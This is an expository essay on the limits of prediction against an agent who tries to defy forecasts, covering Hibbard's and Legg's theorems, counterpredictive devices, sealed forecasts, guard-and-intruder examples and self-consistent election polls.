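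He proved that every predictor fails completely on some sequence that a program can generate. The program runs the predictor to get its first forecast and writes down the opposite symbol. It then gives the predictor that symbol, gets the next forecast, writes down the opposite again, and repeats this forever. The predictor is wrong every time, and the program is only a few lines longer than the predictor. Forecasting with probabilities doesn't help, because the program can write whichever symbol the predictor gives the lower probability.

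Yet Legg also proved that one fairly simple predictor learns to predict every sequence for which some program can compute the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. The result also holds for any faster-growing computable bound. The predictor runs all short programs for a limited time, keeps those whose output matches the sequence so far, and uses one of them to predict the next symbol. Legg remarks that prediction in the limit becomes trivial if you bound the time for generating the sequence but not the time for predicting it.

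The two results are compatible because there is always a sequence that defeats this predictor, but the generator needs more computing power than the predictor to produce it. To write each symbol, the generator has to run the whole predictor, which itself runs every short program up to the time limit.

Legg's flipping method builds a different hard sequence for each predictor, but *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) constructs a single sequence that no *primitive recursive* predictor can predict better than chance in the long run. Primitive recursive programs are roughly those that fix the number of repetitions of every loop before the loop begins. They always finish, though they may take astronomically long. The sequence is built in blocks. For the kth block, a program searches for k³ symbols on which each of the first k predictors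 is wrong about half the time. The search always succeeds because a random block usually has this property. In the long run every primitive recursive predictor is wrong half the time, while the error rate of a more powerful but still computable predictor falls to zero.

According to Leshem, trained language models with fixed weights and finite precision belong to the primitive recursive class if their running time is suitably bounded. The sequence would therefore reduce them to guessing too. Leshem also proves that no computable predictor can do as well as all the others on every sequence, so the more powerful predictor also fails on some sequences. But the paper gives no practical running times, and nobody has suggested that a person could produce such a sequence.

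### Hibbard's theorem

Legg's sequences don't depend on the predictor's forecasts. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* extends Legg's second result to an avoider whose picks can depend on earlier forecasts. The avoider and predictor play matching pennies for infinitely many rounds. Before each round, both see all the earlier picks and predictions, but neither sees the other's next move.

The theorem is that, for any time limit f, there is a predictor that makes only finitely many mistakes against every avoider that keeps to the limit, except possibly in the early rounds. The predictor does the following before round n + 1:

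1. It lists all possible avoider programs that are at most n symbols long, in a fixed order with shorter programs first.
2. It runs each program for up to f(n + 1) steps, giving it the predictions made so far, since these are what the avoider has seen.
3. It crosses off every program that hasn't produced n + 1 picks, and every program whose first n picks differ from the avoider's real ones.
4. It predicts whatever the first remaining program picks in round n + 1. If no program remains, it predicts 1.

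Suppose the avoider is a program that keeps to the limit. Once n is large enough, that program is always on the list, finishes in time and agrees with the avoider's past picks. From then on, only programs higher up the list can cause mistakes. Each can cause only one, because a program that predicts the wrong pick no longer agrees with the record, and the predictor never uses it again. There are only finitely many programs above the right one, so the mistakes eventually stop.

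A toy example has three possible avoiders, listed in the order A, B, C. A always picks 0. B alternates, starting with 0. C picks 0 in the first round, and after that picks the opposite of the predictor's previous prediction. The predictor is playing against C but isn't given that information.

| Round | A would pick | B would pick | C picks | Predictor uses | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
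| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 0 | Right |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A | 0 | Wrong |
| 3 | Crossed off | 0 | 1 | B | 0 | Wrong |
| 4 | Crossed off | Crossed off | 1 | C | 1 | Right |
| 5 | Crossed off | Crossed off | 0 | C | 0 | Right |
| 6 | Crossed off | Crossed off | 1 | C | 1 | Right |

C reacts to the predictor in every round but still loses every round from the fourth onwards, because its rule is to defy the previous prediction, which the predictor has access to.

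An avoider D with enough time can run the predictor's whole procedure and pick the opposite of its next prediction. In round 1 the predictor uses A and names 0, so D picks 1, and the predictor has to cross off A, B and C together. In every later round the predictor names 1 and D picks 0. A longer list wouldn't help, because D would run the predictor with that list too. Running the predictor takes more time than f allows, so D isn't a counterexample to the theorem.

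D also illustrates the other half of Hibbard's theorem: for any time limit, there is an avoider that loses only finitely many rounds to any predictor that keeps to the limit. The proof is the same with the roles exchanged, so the avoider works out which predictor it is facing, calculates the next prediction and picks the other symbol. The theorem therefore favours whichever side, predictor or avoider, has enough computing power to simulate all possible opponents.

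When the two sides are equal, neither has such a strategy, at least if every program has to finish. *The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) proves that the game then has no equilibrium, because each side can find a program that beats almost anything the other chooses, as in a contest to name the largest number. The paper also considers programs that may run forever, counting a program that never answers as picking 0. In that version the predictor wins. It works through a list of all programs, copying each one until a prediction is wrong, then moving to the next. If it copies a program that never answers, it never answers either, so both count as 0 and the prediction is correct. To avoid this match, the avoider would have to discover that the predictor will never answer and then pick 1, which in general would mean solving the halting problem. A real predictor can't use this advantage, because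 nobody can wait for a round that never ends.

An avoider who tosses a fair coin still wins half the rounds against Hibbard's predictor, because no program on the list can predict the tosses. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) explains that the avoider needs about one new random bit per round to maintain this result. A pseudorandom sequence gives no such guarantee, because the program that computes it is on the list.

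### The cost of finding the program

Hibbard's theorem is a very weak guide to what a machine could actually do. It gives no useful limit on how many rounds pass before the mistakes stop, and the predictor has to run every possible short program. The number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length. Under Legg's limit of 2ⁿ steps, predicting round 200 would require running about 2²⁰⁰ programs for 2²⁰⁰ steps each, which is more than 10¹²⁰ steps in total. *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* cites an estimate by Lloyd that the universe can't have performed more than 10¹²⁰ operations in its history. Even at round 200, the list would include no program longer than 199 bits, or about 25 characters of text, and a description of how a person chooses would surely be longer than that.

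The number of mistakes is easier to reduce than the amount of computing. With a million candidate programs, a predictor that always uses the first remaining one could make 999,999 mistakes. If it followed the majority of the remaining programs instead, each mistake would eliminate at least half of them, so it could make no more than 19. Leshem's more powerful predictor refines this idea by giving more weight to programs with better records. But taking a vote, weighted or not, still requires running all the programs.

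Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, studies players that are *finite automata*, machines with a fixed number of internal states. A machine's current state determines its pick, and it moves to a new state after each round depending on whether it won. Makarov proved that a predictor needs roughly 2ⁿ states to win all but finitely many rounds against every avoider with n states, and that 2ⁿ times some power of n is enough. Elchanan Ben-Porath had already shown that, as n grows, a predictor gets almost no benefit from an advantage that is less than exponential.

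This is because an avoider with n states can repeat any pattern of n picks for as long as it keeps losing. The predictor has to remember which pattern it is, which takes about n bits of memory, and a machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. An avoider with a billion states could therefore, in principle, lose to a predictor with around a billion bits of memory, which is less than a phone has. Time is the greater difficulty. Makarov's predictor tries candidate patterns one by one and gives each up only when it loses a round, so it might lose for far longer than anyone would go on playing.

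A predictor needs far fewer states when the avoider's program is known. If an avoider with 100 states is fully known, a predictor can beat it with only 100 states by copying it. If only the avoider's starting state is unknown, 10,000 are enough. If nothing is known except that the avoider has 100 states, the predictor needs about 10³⁰. A brain scan or a long file on someone's habits could therefore help a predictor more than any realistic increase in computing power.

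Hibbard also ran software experiments to test whether computing power decides the game between more modest programs. Both sides learned each other's behaviour with lookup tables, whose size represented their computing resources. After each round the winner's table grew and the loser's shrank. Over a wide range of settings, one side ended up with all the resources and kept them. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) prints the code for one version, where the tables cover histories of up to five symbols. He notes in the code's comments that frequent random choices let the loser come back, and that no side can take everything if total resources grow too fast.

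These experiments are weaker evidence than they look, because the winner of each round gets a larger table for the next one. A small lead would tend to grow even if table size mattered only slightly. The experiments suggest that a larger table helps long before a player can simulate all possible opponents, but they don't show how large an advantage a predictor needs to beat a given avoider.

### Guessing without simulating

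Lloyd proved that a method for predicting every decision maker must sometimes take at least as much effort as making the decision. In the main text of his paper, he makes the broader claim that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the person making it. A story in his appendix is a counterexample to that claim. For years, he and his wife went to lunch at Josie's in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos with posole instead of rice. His wife always knew that he would, without needing a method that works for every decision maker.

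An avoider can take the same shortcut. Suppose a supercomputer spends a year simulating Lloyd's brain and secretly predicts that he will order chile rellenos. Lloyd couldn't repeat a millionth of the calculation, but he can easily guess the result and order something else. People can often work out the predictions of a machine with far more computing power because the predictions are obvious, so the standard reply that they can't is not quite true.

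But as with Scriven's bus passenger, this succeeds only if the predictor's model of Lloyd leaves out his intention to spoil the forecast, and a good enough simulation would include it. In Hibbard's game, a rule for guessing the prediction and defying it is one of the programs on the list, as C was in the toy example. Guessing can therefore win an avoider some early rounds, or many rounds if the predictor's model never includes the avoider's motive, but it doesn't give a weaker avoider a lasting advantage over a predictor with a complete model of them.

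Predictors don't have to simulate people to beat chance either. Aaronson once wrote a program that asked people to press G or H in any order they liked and tried to predict the next key. It only looked up which key had more often followed the same few presses earlier, and it was right about 70 per cent of the time. A predictor needs the enormous computing resources described above to guarantee success against every possible avoider, but it doesn't need that guarantee to predict ordinary people.

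### When the stronger side exploits its model

A stronger agent may want to do more than predict a weaker one correctly. In habryka's *Diagonalization*, the stronger agent foresees even the weaker agent's attempts to anticipate it. It can therefore treat the weaker agent as part of its surroundings and choose the action that leads to the best outcome, taking the weaker agent's reactions into account. Hibbard's stronger avoider does this in matching pennies. In other games, the stronger agent could manipulate the weaker one into doing something useful to it.

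According to habryka, the stronger agent must gather information about how the weaker agent works, use it to predict the weaker agent's behaviour, and search for inputs that lead to the behaviour it wants. The weaker agent can interfere with each step. It can keep adversaries away so that they learn less about it, act erratically so that they need many more predictions to cover what it might do, and stop listening to channels that they control. habryka admits that the model fits reality only roughly, since it leaves out third parties such as auditors who might help the weaker side.

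One commenter warned that erratic behaviour can backfire. If the other side already has a complete model of someone, it may be trying to provoke a surprising move, as when a hacker puts a computer into a state its designers never tested. The commenter recommended sticking to established procedures and doing as few different things as possible. This is good advice for avoiding manipulation but bad advice for an avoider, because it makes their choices much easier to predict.

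Another commenter objected to habryka's use of "diagonalization", arguing that the predictor is the target of diagonalization, not the one doing it. The commenter also saw nothing hostile about simulating someone, since agents who want to coordinate have to reason about each other too. habryka agreed that "diagonalization" was the right name for the narrow idea but wanted a name for the broader practice of simulating others to get round their predictions. Readers suggested "leveling", from poker, and "yomi", Japanese for "reading", which fighting-game players use to mean guessing an opponent's next move.

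Exploiting someone in habryka's sense takes a good model of them and usually more computing power than they have, but a person who reads a leaked prediction of their own behavior can avoid fulfilling it without either.

In *The Unexpected Clanging*, a puzzle posted on the forum LessWrong, the party with more computing power is the one trying to avoid being predicted. A toy monkey with a cymbal is in one of two boxes, and you have to estimate the probability that it is in the first. Omega, an AI that can simulate your whole train of thought, has already worked out your final estimate, p. It has put the monkey in the first box with probability p/2, unless p is 0 or you form no estimate, in which case it has certainly used the first box. If you settle on 60 per cent, the true probability is 30 per cent, and if you settle on 30, it is 15. Only 0 equals half of itself, but if you settle on 0,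 the true probability is 100 per cent. Any estimate you settle on is therefore wrong, even though you know the rule.

A reader suggested escaping by simulating Omega, so that Omega would have to solve the halting problem to predict you. The reply was that you can't finish the simulation, because there is a time limit and Omega has more processing power. This is the standard reply again, here used to defend a stronger avoider. Other readers pointed out that your error can be very small. If you answer 0.1 per cent, you are wrong by only 0.05 percentage points, and you could get closer still with a smaller number. So under this rule Omega can't stop you from being very nearly right, though it can ensure that you are never exactly right.

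### A weaker predictor

More computing power can also be a disadvantage. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers someone two boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In a variant called *Agent Simulates Predictor*, the agent choosing has far more computing power than the predictor, so it simulates the predictor and learns what is in the second box. The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always gains an extra $1,000, and the agent takes both. But the predictor can foresee this reasoning, so it leaves the second box empty and the agent gets only $1,000. An agent less able to simulate the predictor could have received $1,000,000 if the predictor expected it to take one box.

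A predictor with less computing power than the agent may be able to prove what the agent will do, even though it can't simulate it. In one mathematical version, both sides act on proofs. The agent can search through more and longer proofs, but the predictor reasons from stronger axioms, which let it prove that the agent's axioms are sound. It can then find a short proof that the agent will take both boxes at the end of its long search. One of habryka's commenters cites this problem as evidence that agents have no natural order of size, and notes that the bigger agent has to avoid "any sudden movements in its thoughts" if it wants the predictor to fill the box.

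The weaker predictor succeeds only because the agent wants money and doesn't care about proving the predictor wrong. An avoider in the agent's place would simulate the predictor and make the opposite choice from the one it predicted. If the predictor's axioms are sound, it could not have found a proof, of any length, of what the avoider would choose.

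## Predictions the person learns without computing them

Once a prediction leaks, the predictor can't recover its advantage by computing more.

### The red and green box

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), the philosopher Jenann Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, and it flashes the other one. An engineer could build it around a single inverter, the circuit element that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If red is 0 and green is 1, a prediction x makes the box flash 1 − x. The prediction is correct only if x = 1 − x, which requires x = 1/2, and neither light has that value.

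Ismael contrasts this with the case where the avoider has to repeat the predictor's calculation, so it matters who calculates faster. With the box, speed makes no difference, because even a predictor with unlimited time, computing power and information about the past has to hand over its prediction before the flash, and the prediction then helps to cause the flash. Ismael therefore rejects Lloyd's explanation that decisions feel open because simulating yourself takes more work than being yourself. Even someone who could simulate their own decision instantly could look at the result and decide otherwise.

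The red and green box can be so simple because the predictor has already done the computing and someone delivers the forecast to the box. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) proves that, for any deterministic predictor with a fixed time limit, one can design an experiment whose result begins with the opposite of the digit the predictor forecasts. Unlike the box, this experiment has to run the whole predictor before flipping the digit, as Legg's sequence generator does.

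A predictor can avoid being wrong about such a device if it can answer at random and only has to make claims about probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a machine that queries an oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above one half. It prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so any fixed answer is wrong. But if the oracle chooses its answer by tossing a fair coin, the machine prints 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle's rules allow either answer when the probability is exactly one half. The oracle's answer is then not a mistake, but it doesn't help anyone predict the next digit. Tossing a coin would not help a predictor that has to name the colour of the box's light, because the box would flash the other colour whatever the predictor said.

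### Which assumption fails

The box can seem to refute determinism. A predictor given all the facts and the laws of nature should be able to work out which light will flash, yet any prediction it gives the box will be wrong.

But suppose a fault in the predictor's cable lets it send the box only the word "red". If the predictor knows about the fault, it can work out that the box will receive "red" and flash green, write "green" in a private log, and be right. Ismael likewise sees no difficulty in predicting the box when someone else supplies its input. The past fixes the flash here, and the predictor knows what color it will be, but the predictor can't send the box that conclusion and still be right.

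Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers emphasized in 2010 that a prediction made inside the universe is a physical event, so a device can detect it and react. Dorst (2022), in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, illustrates this by imagining an intelligence that watches the universe from outside. It could foresee everything the device does, because the device could never receive its forecasts. On this view, a world that is predictable from outside need not be predictable to something inside it.

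Dorst accepts this but thinks it leaves something unexplained. Everyone agrees that a perfect predictor can't give a working box a correct prediction, because that would be a contradiction. He wants to know what stops a predictor inside the universe from knowing the complete state of the world, knowing the laws, and correctly computing what follows from them. It must be unable to do at least one of these.

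Ismael thinks the predictor can't know the complete state. In Newton's physics, a list of what has happened so far settles what happens next only if the list is complete, because an object missing from it could exert a force. The predictor could keep adding to its list forever without being able to confirm that nothing is missing. Her argument is neater in Einstein's special relativity, where no influence travels faster than light. Suppose the predictor sits beside the box and announces its prediction one second before the flash. During that second, influences that were up to about 300,000 kilometres away when the predictor spoke can reach the box, and the predictor could not have detected them before speaking. So it could not have known everything that determines the flash when it made its prediction.

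This rules out a guarantee, but it hardly explains why a prediction about a box on a table should always fail. Nothing from 300,000 kilometres away normally interferes with such a box. Dorst objects that the predictor doesn't need to *know* that its list is complete. It could stop looking, guess that it has found everything, and happen to be right. He also imagines a universe like the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. If the grid had labelled edges, a predictor could inspect all of it. Small measurement errors don't explain the failure either, since an engineer can build a box that behaves the same way despite them.

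Dorst himself argues that the predictor must be wrong about the laws. He defends *Humeanism*, the view that laws of nature summarize everything that ever happens and do not make it happen. He compares them to a melody, which depends on all of its notes, including those still to come. The flash is one of the events the laws have to summarize, so if a predictor had the right facts, calculated correctly and still got the flash wrong, its supposed laws were not the true summary. To show what he thinks is wrong with the rival view, Dorst imagines that God has written the whole future on a stone tablet. Anyone who read the tablet and fed its forecast to the box must have misread a plain word such as "red", however often they checked, and nobody could say why. Dorst admits that his solution works only if there are not yet any facts about the future, and it is unclear whether that fits with relativity.

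A less exotic explanation for the failure is that the predictor can't finish its calculation. To calculate the flash, a predictor that announces its real prediction must first calculate its own announcement, but that announcement depends on the result of the calculation it is still doing. Ismael describes how the predictor then goes round in circles, since each time it works out what it will predict, it has a reason to change the prediction. The calculation fails even if the laws themselves are not too hard to compute, which is the explanation Dorst considers and sets aside. Neither a correct guess about the state of the world nor more speed would help, because the predictor would still have to simulate itself and would go through the same cycle.

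Whichever explanation is best, the predictor can make a correct prediction as long as the box doesn't receive it.

### Whether the person could believe the prediction

People are not inverters, and most have no wish to defy a forecast about an everyday choice. The British brain researcher Donald MacKay still saw a problem with telling anyone what they were about to decide. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagines a scientist who can see everything in a man's brain and calculate his next decision. The scientist's description may be accurate while he keeps it to himself, but if the man reads and believes it, his brain changes and the description no longer fits. The man therefore "would be wrong to believe" it. MacKay concludes that the description is not the truth, because he thinks anyone would be right to believe the truth.

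MacKay accepts that some descriptions of a person stay accurate after the person sees them. If a scientist wants to tell a man how fast he is breathing, the scientist can calculate how the news will change the man's breathing and adjust the figure until it matches the new rate. But MacKay thinks this is impossible for the part of the brain that takes in the description.

MacKay's *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* uses the same argument to separate voluntary actions from involuntary ones. Nobody can stop a sneeze that is far enough along by hearing that it is coming, but someone who hears that they are about to choose porridge over prunes has received "merely an invitation to choose how to act", which they may accept or decline. If the observer adjusts the prediction to account for its effect on the person, he must then account for the effect of that adjustment, and so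 on without end. MacKay stresses that none of this requires a gap in the physical causes of brain activity.

In *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Fink doubts that the series must be endless. A prediction could account for its own effects and remain true when the person hears it, as the figure for breathing does. Somebody who likes porridge and hears that they will choose porridge will probably eat it. Fink concludes that the person merely lacks knowledge that others may have. He admits that his confidence that such predictions exist is a fallible intuition.

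For most people, it seems possible to adjust a forecast so that they can hear it, believe it and still fulfil it, and finding such forecasts has become a subject of its own. No adjustment works for an avoider, who takes prunes on hearing "porridge" and porridge on hearing "prunes". This doesn't show that the truth about the choice differs from one person to another, as MacKay suggests it does. "Nobody in this room is speaking" can be true until someone says it aloud. In the same way, the scientist's note can be true while it is in his pocket, although it would have become false if he had shown it to the avoider. And an avoider who has read "porridge" can correctly believe that they will take prunes.

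### Sealed predictions

Keeping a prediction secret doesn't make it less accurate. Scriven argues that even God can know what we will do only by keeping that knowledge from us or taking away our ability to be contrary. But other people have no reason to believe a predictor that says afterwards, "I knew you would do that."

Aaronson's remedy is for the predictor to seal its written forecast in an envelope before the person chooses, and for everyone to read it afterwards. With two options, one success proves little because a guess has an even chance of being right, but the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Witnesses should check that there is only one envelope, because a fraud could prepare one for each option and open the one that matched the person's choice.

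Cryptographers have a version without paper, called a *commitment*. It works like this:

1. The predictor attaches a long random number to its forecast, for example "left" followed by sixty random digits.
2. It puts the result through a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string and is very hard to reverse.
3. It publishes the string before the avoider chooses.
4. After the choice it publishes the forecast and the random number, and anyone can repeat the hashing to check that the string matches.

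Without the random number, the commitment would reveal the prediction. The avoider could hash "left" and "right", which takes two short calculations, and choose the option whose hash did not match the published string. This would defeat the predictor however much computing power it had.

The commitment has to hide the forecast from the avoider and stop the predictor from changing it later. No purely mathematical commitment can do both against opponents with unlimited computing power. With an ordinary hash function, an extremely powerful predictor might find one random number that makes the string open as "left" and another that makes it open as "right", so its record would not prove which one it had forecast. The avoider should insist on a commitment that can be opened in only one way, however much computing power the predictor has. Only the secrecy then depends on limited computing power,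 and the avoider, who would have to break it, has less than the predictor.

Sealing a forecast hides it from the avoider until the choice is over. But each opened envelope gives the avoider another example of how the predictor makes forecasts. After enough examples, the avoider may be able to guess the next one, and the contest is again about whether the avoider can recompute the forecast before choosing.

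### Predictions that someone acts on

A forecast sealed in an envelope can impress an audience, but it can't prevent a burglary or save an insurance company money. For uses like these, the predictor has to act on the forecast, and the avoider may see the action in time to do something else.

The insurance agent in Scriven's example reveals his forecast when he refuses to cover a driver. He could reveal less by also refusing some drivers he expects to be safe. Suppose he expects 10 out of 100 applicants to have a serious accident. If he refuses only those 10, anyone he refuses can infer the forecast. If he also refuses 9 of the other 90 at random, only 10 of the 19 refusals, or about 53 per cent, are based on a forecast of an accident. A refused driver can then no longer tell what the agent expects, but the company loses nine good customers.

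It would be strange for an insurer to pay to keep its forecast secret, since a refused driver who proves the forecast wrong costs it nothing. Many other precautions help only if the predicted event happens, so a leaked prediction can be disastrous.

### Two doors

A warehouse has two doors and one guard, who stops an intruder only if they are at the same door. A machine predicts which door tonight's intruder will use. If the intruder follows their usual habits, the machine is right 90 per cent of the time.

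In the first case, the guard stands in plain view at the door the machine predicted. The intruder sees the guard and goes in by the other door. The machine's computing only determines which door is unguarded, so the guard would catch no one even if the machine were right about people's habits 99 or 100 per cent of the time.

If the guard hides behind the predicted door, the intruder has nothing to react to. The guard now succeeds 90 per cent of the time. An intruder who suspects a trap but can't tell where it is can toss a coin to choose a door, which reduces the guard's success rate to 50 per cent.

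A leak can also be partial. Suppose the intruder sees a light under one of the two doors, and the lit door is the guard's 70 per cent of the time. If the intruder picks the dark door, the guard succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, assuming nobody has told the guard or the machine about the light. Even a fairly unreliable clue therefore cuts the guard's success rate from 90 per cent to 30, while a coin toss would cut it only to 50.

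| Guards | What the intruder does | Guards' success |
|---|---|---|
| One, in view at the predicted door | Uses the other door | 0% |
| One, hidden, but with a light that is right 70% of the time | Uses the dark door | 30% |
| One, hidden | Tosses a coin | 50% |
| One, hidden | Follows habit | 90% |
| Two, one at each door | Uses either door | 100% |

The two guards in the bottom row can stand in full view. The intruder learns nothing about the forecast from seeing them, because they would be there whatever the machine had predicted. This arrangement doesn't need the machine, but it does need a guard for every door, which is manageable with two doors and much less so with a thousand.

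The predictor can also exploit the intruder's reaction. It can put a dummy in a guard's uniform at the left door and hide the real guard at the right. An intruder who trusts what they see goes right and gets caught every time, which is better for the guard than the 90 per cent from hiding alone. This is the same trick as sending "red" to the box because you want it to flash green. Scriven remarks, in discussing a paradox about a surprise party, that it is especially difficult to infer what someone predicts from what they announce, and the same is true of what they do. An intruder who knows about dummies can't tell whether a figure at the left door is a dummy or a guard, and may have to go back to tossing a coin. A leak therefore reliably helps the avoider only if they have reason to think it is genuine.

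### When an action reveals the prediction

The guard in plain view reveals the forecast while the intruder can still change their mind. Police who expect a burglary can avoid this by waiting out of sight until the burglar is inside, then making the arrest. The burglar learns that the police expected the break-in, but too late to choose another shop. Arresting the person at home the day before would also prevent the burglary, but it would take away the person's choice, so nobody would find out whether the forecast was right. The police can wait only when it is acceptable to let the crime begin, as it may be for a burglary but not for a bombing.

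A delayed arrest can still spoil the next forecast if the burglar's friends hear about it. This is why Scriven advises saving secret data for a large gain. Suppose a warehouse holds goods worth $1,000 on each of nine nights and $20,000 on the tenth, and someone tries to steal them every night. The guard has secret information that will certainly catch the thief on one night. After that, the thieves know about it and start making their choices by tossing coins. On the other nine nights, the guard is right half the time.

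If the guard uses the secret on the first night, the expected value of the goods saved is $1,000 for that night, plus half of the $8,000 at stake over the next eight nights, plus half of the $20,000 on the tenth, for a total of $15,000. If the guard waits until the tenth night, the total is half of $9,000 plus the whole $20,000, or $24,500. The secret is worth half the value of the goods on the night it is used, which is $500 on an ordinary night and $10,000 on the tenth.

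This calculation assumes that using the secret once reveals it. If the police can make an arrest look like the result of an alarm or a passing patrol car, the thieves may not realize that anyone predicted what they would do, and the police can use the same information again. Waiting is also risky, because the thieves may change their habits before the valuable night comes.

People can also hide a forecast while acting on it by making the action look the same whichever option the machine predicted. The warehouse could put a closed sentry box at each door, so that the doors look alike from outside, and station its one guard in the box at the predicted door. Against an intruder who follows habit, the guard succeeds 90 per cent of the time, as when hiding, and the company pays for two sentry boxes but not for a second guard. The boxes conceal the guard's position as the envelope conceals a written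 forecast, and they fail in similar ways. The intruder may have watched the guard walk in, or may hear a cough. After several nights, the thieves whom the guard has caught can share what they saw and work out how the machine chooses a door.

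## Forecasts that stay true after publication

Pollsters, like economists who forecast prices, can't keep their forecasts secret, because their job is to publish them. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction*, he thought that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did, and so invalidate itself. If the forecaster adjusts the figure to allow for the reaction, people react to the new figure, which leads to the same endless series of corrections that MacKay described for one man.

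### Solving for the reaction

Two papers published in 1954 answered Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon dealt with elections. Write P for the published figure and R(P) for the result once people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if

R(P) = P.

Such a figure is a *self-consistent forecast*. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that at least one exists if the result has upper and lower limits and R is continuous, meaning a tiny change in the published figure never makes the result jump.

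For a single percentage, the proof uses the gap R(P) − P between the result and the published forecast. The gap can't be negative when P is 0, because no result is below 0, and it can't be positive when P is 100, because no result is above 100. If the gap never jumps as P changes, it must be zero for at least one P from 0 to 100, and the result then matches the forecast.

Suppose candidate A would get 56 per cent of the vote if nobody published a poll. Some voters like an underdog, so for every point by which the forecast puts A above 50, half a point of the vote moves from A to B (and the other way round below 50). Then

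R(P) = 56 − ½(P − 50).

If the pollster publishes 56, three points move away from A, and A gets 53. The self-consistent forecast is the P for which R(P) = P. This gives 1.5P = 81, so P = 54. If the pollster publishes 54, two points move away from A, and A gets 54.

The pollster could also have found 54 by repeated correction. Publishing 53 would produce 54.5, publishing 54.5 would produce 53.75, and the figures would converge on 54. But if voters react four times as strongly, so that the result moves two points for each point of forecast, the corrections run 56, 44, 68, 20 and then alternate between 100 and 0 forever. The pollster can still find the self-consistent forecast, 52, by solving the equation. In *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, Grunberg and Modigliani trace the belief that correct public prediction might be impossible to this endless series of corrections.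 However, as this example shows, a correct forecast can exist even when the corrections never settle.

But the pollster has to know R to solve the equation. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this requires knowing how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct public forecast may exist without forecasters ever finding it. If only half of the voters who would react to the poll believe it, publishing 54 gives A 55, and the correct forecast would have been 54.8. A one-point error matters little to a pollster, but it may matter more in some markets. Palacio-Vera describes Rothschild's model of farm prices, in which a perfect public forecast lets the price reach equilibrium, while an imperfect one prevents it from ever doing so.

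It is also unclear how strongly real voters react. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about the strength of both the underdog effect and its opposite, the bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards whoever is ahead.

### Reactions that jump

Scriven objected to Simon that voters' reactions to a forecast may not be continuous. A forecast of 49.9 per cent for A predicts a loss and one of 50.1 per cent predicts a win, so one would expect reactions to jump at 50 per cent.

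Say that A would get 54 per cent without a poll, and that 6 per cent of the electorate are A's supporters who will switch to B as soon as a forecast has A winning. Any published figure above 50 then gives A 48 per cent, and any figure of 50 or less gives A 54. No figure makes itself true. The pollster can't even name the winner, because whichever candidate the forecast favours will lose. (If only 3 per cent would switch, there would be no difficulty, since publishing 51 would give A 51.)

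Nobody in this electorate needs to be an avoider. Scriven mentions people who want a candidate to know that he has some support but don't want him to win. They vote for him if they think he will lose, so a poll that shows him winning gives them a good reason not to vote for him.

Real voters probably wouldn't all switch at the same figure. If the 6 per cent switch gradually as the forecast rises from 49 to 51, R is continuous again, and a forecast of 50.25 is self-consistent. That forecast would be very hard to use, because if the pollster publishes 50.5 by mistake, A gets 49.5 and loses. Polls commonly have a margin of error of about three points, so Simon's theorem is little help here even though its conditions hold.

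Prices can also rule out a statistically correct public prediction. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, such a prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Scriven also thought that one rich avoider could spoil Simon's forecast on purpose, but the avoider would need more than the forecast itself. Suppose the pollster forecasts exactly 5,400 votes for A out of 10,000. The avoider should vote for A if the other 9,999 voters give A 5,400, and against A if they give A 5,399, so the avoider has to know how everyone else will vote. Simon's pollster knows two things that voters don't: how they would have voted without a forecast and how they react to one. Scriven suggests that the avoider get the first by repeating the poll "if bribery fails", and thinks the second is only a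 little harder to get. A leaked forecast therefore lets an avoider manage without data or calculation when it is about the avoider's own choice, but not when it is about a crowd, because the result then depends on everyone else as well. The avoider in this example also changes the result by only one vote, so a forecast of 54%, to the nearest whole per cent, would still be correct.

### One avoider and two options

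With a single avoider, no crowd smooths out the jump. Like the red and green box, the avoider falsifies either announcement, so neither point prediction is self-consistent. The 1954 theorem doesn't apply because no value between 0 and 1 can be announced.

The predictor can also announce a probability. Let P now be the announced probability that the avoider will pick 1, and let R(P) be the probability that the avoider picks 1 after hearing it. Whether a self-consistent forecast, one with R(P) = P, exists depends on how the avoider responds to an announcement of one half.

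If an avoider tosses a fair coin whatever the forecast P, the probability R(P) of picking 1 is always 1/2, so a forecast of 1/2 is self-consistent. The same forecast is self-consistent for an avoider who picks 1 with probability 1 − P. But no probability forecast is self-consistent for an avoider who picks 1 if P is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 1/2 makes this avoider certain to pick 0, and every other forecast is off by more than 1/2.

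The drawback of the avoider's rule is that a bystander who knows it and has heard the announcement can tell exactly what the avoider will do. Someone who decides by tossing a coin cannot falsify a forecast of one half, but bystanders cannot predict the choice better than chance.

### Calibration against an opponent

Statisticians have studied whether an opponent can discredit a probability forecaster over a long run of forecasts. Their usual example is a rain forecaster whose opponent controls the weather.

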